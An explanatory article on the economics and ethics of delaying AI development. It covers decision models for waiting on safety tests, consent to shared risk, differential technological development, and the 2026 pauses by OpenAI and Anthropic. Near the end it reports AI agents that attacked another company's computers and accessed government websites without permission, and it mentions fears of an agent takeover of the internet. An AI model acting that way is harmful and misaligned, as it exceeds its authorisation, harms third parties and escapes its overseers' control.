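| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for the test | 90 | 0 | 85.5 | 10 |

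Waiting gives up 9.5 in expectation and avoids an expected loss of 50. It also has the smallest regret, and its worst outcome is no worse than that of never using the technology. If a good test is coming, people who disagree about how to decide under uncertainty can still agree to wait.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches a share s of unsafe technologies and wrongly fails a share f of safe ones, and people obey the result, waiting is worth

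85.5 × (1 − f) − 50 × (1 − s)

| Unsafe technologies caught | Safe technologies wrongly failed | Value of waiting | Better than acting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 85.5 | yes |
| 50% | 0% | 60.5 | yes |
| 19% | 0% | 45 | equal |
| 90% | 10% | 72 | yes |
| 80% | 20% | 58.4 | yes |
| 70% | 30% | 44.9 | no |

A test that never rejects a safe technology is worth waiting for even if it misses four-fifths of the unsafe ones. A test that is wrong equally often in both directions has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be worth the wait. Even if such a test were right 80 per cent of the time, about five in six of the technologies it rejected would be safe, because most technologies in the example are safe. Developers would know this and press to launch anyway, so the test would be hard to obey.

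With a perfect test, waiting is better than acting now if the delay loses less than 53 per cent of the benefit. If the chance of harm is only 1 per cent, the two options are almost equally good, at 89.1 for waiting and 89 for acting now.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to an economy in which each industry can adopt a new technology. The technology may prove disastrous, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is some evidence of safety. For example, if people initially see a 10 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and such disasters strike at a rate of 10 per cent a year, their estimate falls to about 4 per cent after 10 years without one and 1.5 per cent after 20. The best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could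 do least damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little of a benefit that keeps growing. But in their model a disaster harms only the industries that have adopted the technology. Keeping AI out of schools could protect schoolchildren from harmful teaching software, but not from a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory. They also do not count the deaths that earlier adoption might have prevented.

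People may also learn very little by waiting. Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about AI's harms mainly from its use, the case for faster adoption is stronger, especially if adoption can be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and over time, and conclude that limiting how fast a technology can scale up, and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. Such a limit helps less if danger appears suddenly, since earlier, weaker systems might then give no warning.

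For AI, much of the evidence would have to come from safety research, and nobody knows how productive that research is. Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling and delay development by no more than a year. In one scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced system 57 times less dangerous. This would take at least 17 months of a company's entire computing power, out of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

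### Which losses are final?

Supporters of delay often point out that extinction is permanent, whereas a postponed technology can still be developed later. Supporters of speed answer that delay also has irreversible effects, because a late cure can't help people who have already died.

For the person who dies, an early death from disease is as permanent as one caused by AI. But a society can end a delay that proves to be a mistake, whereas nobody would be left to correct an extinction. Quasi-option value depends on this ability to change course. The deaths during a delay count against it and can outweigh the value of waiting if there are enough of them, but they don't eliminate that value.

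Inaction can also close off options. If a country fails to cut its greenhouse gas emissions today, those gases may stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. A temporary ban on AI might become permanent, and society would then lose the option it was trying to protect.

In the example, if a delay has a probability q of turning into a permanent ban worth 0, the value of waiting for a perfect test falls to 85.5 × (1 − q). Waiting is still better than acting now unless q is above 47 per cent. For the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is 23 per cent. A moderate chance of a permanent ban is therefore a good reason to reject delays that would produce little evidence, but a weaker reason to reject delays that would produce a lot.

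The design of a ban affects q. A ban that expires on a fixed date is less likely to become permanent, but it may expire before the evidence arrives. The October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, described in You On AI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, would instead keep the ban until scientists agreed that development was safe and the public supported it. This avoids ending the ban on an arbitrary date, but people might never agree that the conditions had been met. Even then, a later government could usually repeal the ban, unless it was enforced by a government too powerful for anyone to remove. The means of enforcement therefore matters as well as the length of the delay.

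### Who may expose everyone to a risk?

Even if launching superintelligence had the highest expected value, a company would not necessarily be entitled to launch it. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help. A company that launched superintelligence would put billions of people at risk without their consent.

The Rio Declaration partly recognises this problem. Principle 10 calls for concerned citizens to take part in environmental decisions, and Principle 19 requires states to inform and consult other states that their activities might seriously harm. Neither principle gives those citizens or states a veto.

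Giving everyone a veto would bring back the paralysis Sunstein describes. If launches and bans both needed unanimous consent, one person who feared extinction could block a launch, and one person dying of cancer could block a ban. Anyone who thinks only launches need consent has to explain why imposing a risk differs from withholding a benefit.

The philosopher Stephen John argues that governments have a stronger duty not to harm people than to help them, so causing harm is worse than forgoing a benefit. The *harm principle*, the view that governments may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, also gives priority to avoiding harm. Under this principle, a dying patient could take an experimental drug that endangered nobody else, but not one that might start a lethal epidemic.

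Supporters of faster technological development can argue that a ban actively prevents people from helping others, like stopping a surgeon at gunpoint. This is a reasonable objection to banning safe research. It is weaker when the research endangers others, because a person's claim to treatment does not normally include a right to risk a neighbour's life to get it.

People impose some risks on each other without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and most people accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and insurers can compensate many of the injured. Superintelligence compares badly on the size of the risk and on compensation. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, and nobody could compensate the victims. Whether nearly everyone would benefit depends on how the technology's owners shared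 the gains.

A vote might give a launch more legitimacy than a company's decision, but voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of people elsewhere, and children and future generations cannot vote. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that people should not impose on later generations conditions that they could not accept themselves. This principle counts against leaving survivors in a ruined world or under a permanent tyranny, and also against a ban that condemned later generations to avoidable disease. The principle is harder to apply to extinction, because there would be no later generations.

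## Is there an alternative to speeding up or slowing down everything?

People can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. The world is safer if outbreak detection and fast vaccines come before tools that make pathogens easy to design, whatever the overall pace of progress. This is harder with AI, because the same system can be both the danger and the defence. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried short delays instead. Forecasters estimate that one of these delays, which lasted six weeks, puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

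### The order of arrival

Bostrom named one alternative *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential. But governments and funders could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially technologies that protect people from the dangerous ones.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 14, and each year the technology exists without the defence carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe.

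| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | year 10 | year 14 | 4 | 4% |
| Everything a year earlier | year 9 | year 13 | 4 | 4% |
| Everything at double speed | year 5 | year 7 | 2 | 2% |
| Everything at half speed | year 20 | year 28 | 8 | 8% |
| Defence alone two years earlier | year 10 | year 12 | 2 | 2% |
| Defence two years earlier, danger two years later | year 12 | year 12 | 0 | 0% |

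Moving everything forward by a year, as in Ord's advancements, leaves people exposed for just as long. Doubling the speed of everything halves the exposure, which is how faster growth helps in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Bringing only the defence forward by two years also halves it, and is surely easier than doubling the speed of all progress. The last policy in the table makes people wait two extra years for whatever good the dangerous technology does, a drawback the table leaves out.

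In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it, such as vaccines and safety systems. They also recommend promoting substitutes, which offer much the same benefit as a risky technology with less danger. Their model is clean energy, where a government that makes solar power cheaper than coal reduces the harm from coal without having to ban it.

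### Designing pathogens and stopping them

Biology has examples of all these kinds of technology. AI tools that design proteins or viral genomes could help someone make a virus more contagious or better at evading immunity. On the protective side, laboratories can test sewage for new viruses and find them before hospitals do. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner has about a twenty-fifth as many infections. Air filters work even against viruses that nobody has identified.

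Vaccines show why speeding up all of biology might not help. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. Better design software would save a vaccine maker little time, but it might remove an attacker's main obstacle. Vaccine factories and standing clinical-trial networks would mostly help defenders.

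Sandbrink and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz compared kinds of vaccine as possible substitutes for one another. Some use a modified virus to carry their contents into cells, and research on these can teach people how to get a virus past existing immunity. RNA vaccines need no such carrier, and research on them produces much less knowledge that an attacker could use. A funder who prefers RNA vaccines therefore limits the spread of dangerous knowledge while giving up little protection.

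### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version of accelerationism called *d/acc* in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he considers AI different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on Earth.

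He wants people to speed up four kinds of protection: infrastructure that survives disasters and war, defences against disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true. He argues that societies tend to be freer where defence is easier than attack, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

Unlike e/acc's founders, who trust markets to find good uses for technology, Buterin thinks the pursuit of profit alone will not produce enough protection. For example, clean air in a station benefits every passenger, including those who would never pay for it, so companies supply too little of it. He also wants humans to stay in charge, whereas e/acc's founders express no special loyalty to biological life in their notes. Both movements dislike central control. Buterin prefers tools that people can use without a powerful authority deciding who is dangerous, and this gives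 them a real advantage over strict policing as a remedy for Bostrom's vulnerable world.

Buterin's form of accelerationism includes a plan for a worldwide pause in case superintelligence comes too soon for defences to be ready. In *d/acc: one year later*, from January 2025, he proposed first making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large AI chips would need new approval every week from three international bodies, which could approve only all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt an ally.

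### Telling protection from danger

Most technologies can both reduce risk and add to it. Developers adopted training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which drew more money into the AI race. The same problem arises in software security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and AI-driven searches are finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry. An attacker could use the same AI to find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

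People also misjudge how a technology will affect risk. A missile shield seems purely defensive, but a country that trusts its shield may be more willing to strike first, and its rivals may build more missiles. A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

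Funders don't have to classify every technology. Methods for making viruses more contagious could clearly start a pandemic, while sewage monitoring is very unlikely to. When a technology's effects are mixed, funders can ask who gains most and who gains first. For example, a company that uses AI to find flaws in its own code can fix them before releasing the AI to anyone else.

Uncooperative rivals are a bigger obstacle to delaying a dangerous technology than to advancing a protective one. When Germany subsidised solar power and Chinese factories expanded to meet demand, panels became cheap for everybody, including countries that cared little about the climate. One country could likewise develop a vaccine and give it away. But a country that slows its AI development alone may simply fall behind.

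The think tank Institute for Progress has a proposal for AI that resembles differential development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest deciding in advance when AI that automates AI research would become too dangerous. If AI reached that point, governments would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety or wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, so they also look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never came.

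### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI was the first to slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026, says it did so because a group of its AI agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules.

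In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 11-day pause therefore produced some specific controls, though they contain a misbehaving model without improving its behavior.

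Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the general argument that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

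Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues for saving the pause for the last stage.

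On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

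Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely.

### How much time the delays bought

A six-week delay at one company gives the world much less than six weeks of extra time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland points out that only the pretraining run is late, while other research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make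 up for some, but not all, of the delay.

A rule that slows every new model achieves more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how waiting would affect when AI could fully automate AI research and nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest model from Lifland's group to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

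| Wait after each new model | AI research automated | Most white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Each wait also slows work on the next model, so the delays add up, but only slowly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the effect stayed proportional, delaying superintelligence by one year would take a wait of about six months after every model. These are median estimates from one group, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Even so, they suggest that Amodei's proposed waiting period would not produce the year or two he hopes for.

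### The accelerationist response

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told the companies that if they thought superintelligence was dangerous, the easiest solution was "to agree not to build it". He accused them of making their preferred regulations a condition, according to Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry argued that slowing down helps established companies just as their competitors are catching up, and that Trump said the United States could not give up its lead over China.

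A company can have selfish motives and still be right about the danger, but the charge of self-interest is a good reason to ask for proof. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

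Sacks's advice works only if every company able to build superintelligence follows it. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories were being equally careful. It wants common standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

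Some people who want fast progress support a slower pace. Huang and Isaac report that Musk, whose company names Type II as a goal, agreed with Amodei in September that AI should slow down. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slower AI development is smoother and so turns out faster. One possible reason is political. Fist and colleagues warn that a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres, which would delay progress far more than a few weeks of testing.

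### One company's delay and everyone's

Suppose companies work independently and the leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader waits d months, the world waits for

the smaller of d and L

If a company with a two-month lead pauses for a year, it delays the technology by two months, after which somebody else builds it. A pause by a company in second place might not delay it at all. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year pause by all the American companies would therefore delay the technology by 6 to 12 months if Chinese companies kept their present speed.

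ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already succeeded, so they would have less to learn from if the Americans released models later. Limits on computing power might also slow the Americans less than people expect. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing, a laboratory that gives up half its computers falls behind by only about a third of a step.

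Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Neither government seems keen on a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

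How to read Amodei's objections also depends on whether one country pauses or every country does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. Amodei's point about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and he would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

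### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom and others calculated the losses if superintelligence arrived a year later for everybody. Nobody has yet imposed such a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-week delay for the whole world would mean at most about 7 million deaths that earlier AI could have prevented. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay amounts to two to three days, which would mean at most 340,000 to 510,000 such deaths. A three-day delay would also put only about one part in 600 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

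Even those death tolls are probably overestimates, because scientists can keep using existing AI to improve medicine while companies hold back the next model. Semafor's *View* argues that today's systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now.

If Anthropic delays its next training run by six weeks, its staff get the full six weeks for extra safety work, although the world waits only a few days. If that work succeeds, the benefit is large relative to the wait. However, the work mainly makes Anthropic's own models safer, unless the company publishes what it learns and its rivals use it.

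A delay can raise the total risk if it lets a less careful company get ahead. Suppose a careful company has a 60 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it does and 20 per cent if a rival does. The total risk is then 14 per cent. If a delay cuts the careful company's risk to 9 per cent, the total falls only if its chance of being first stays above about 55 per cent. A delay shared by every company would avoid this problem, but the world would wait the full time. By the earlier comparison with deaths, each year of delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile.
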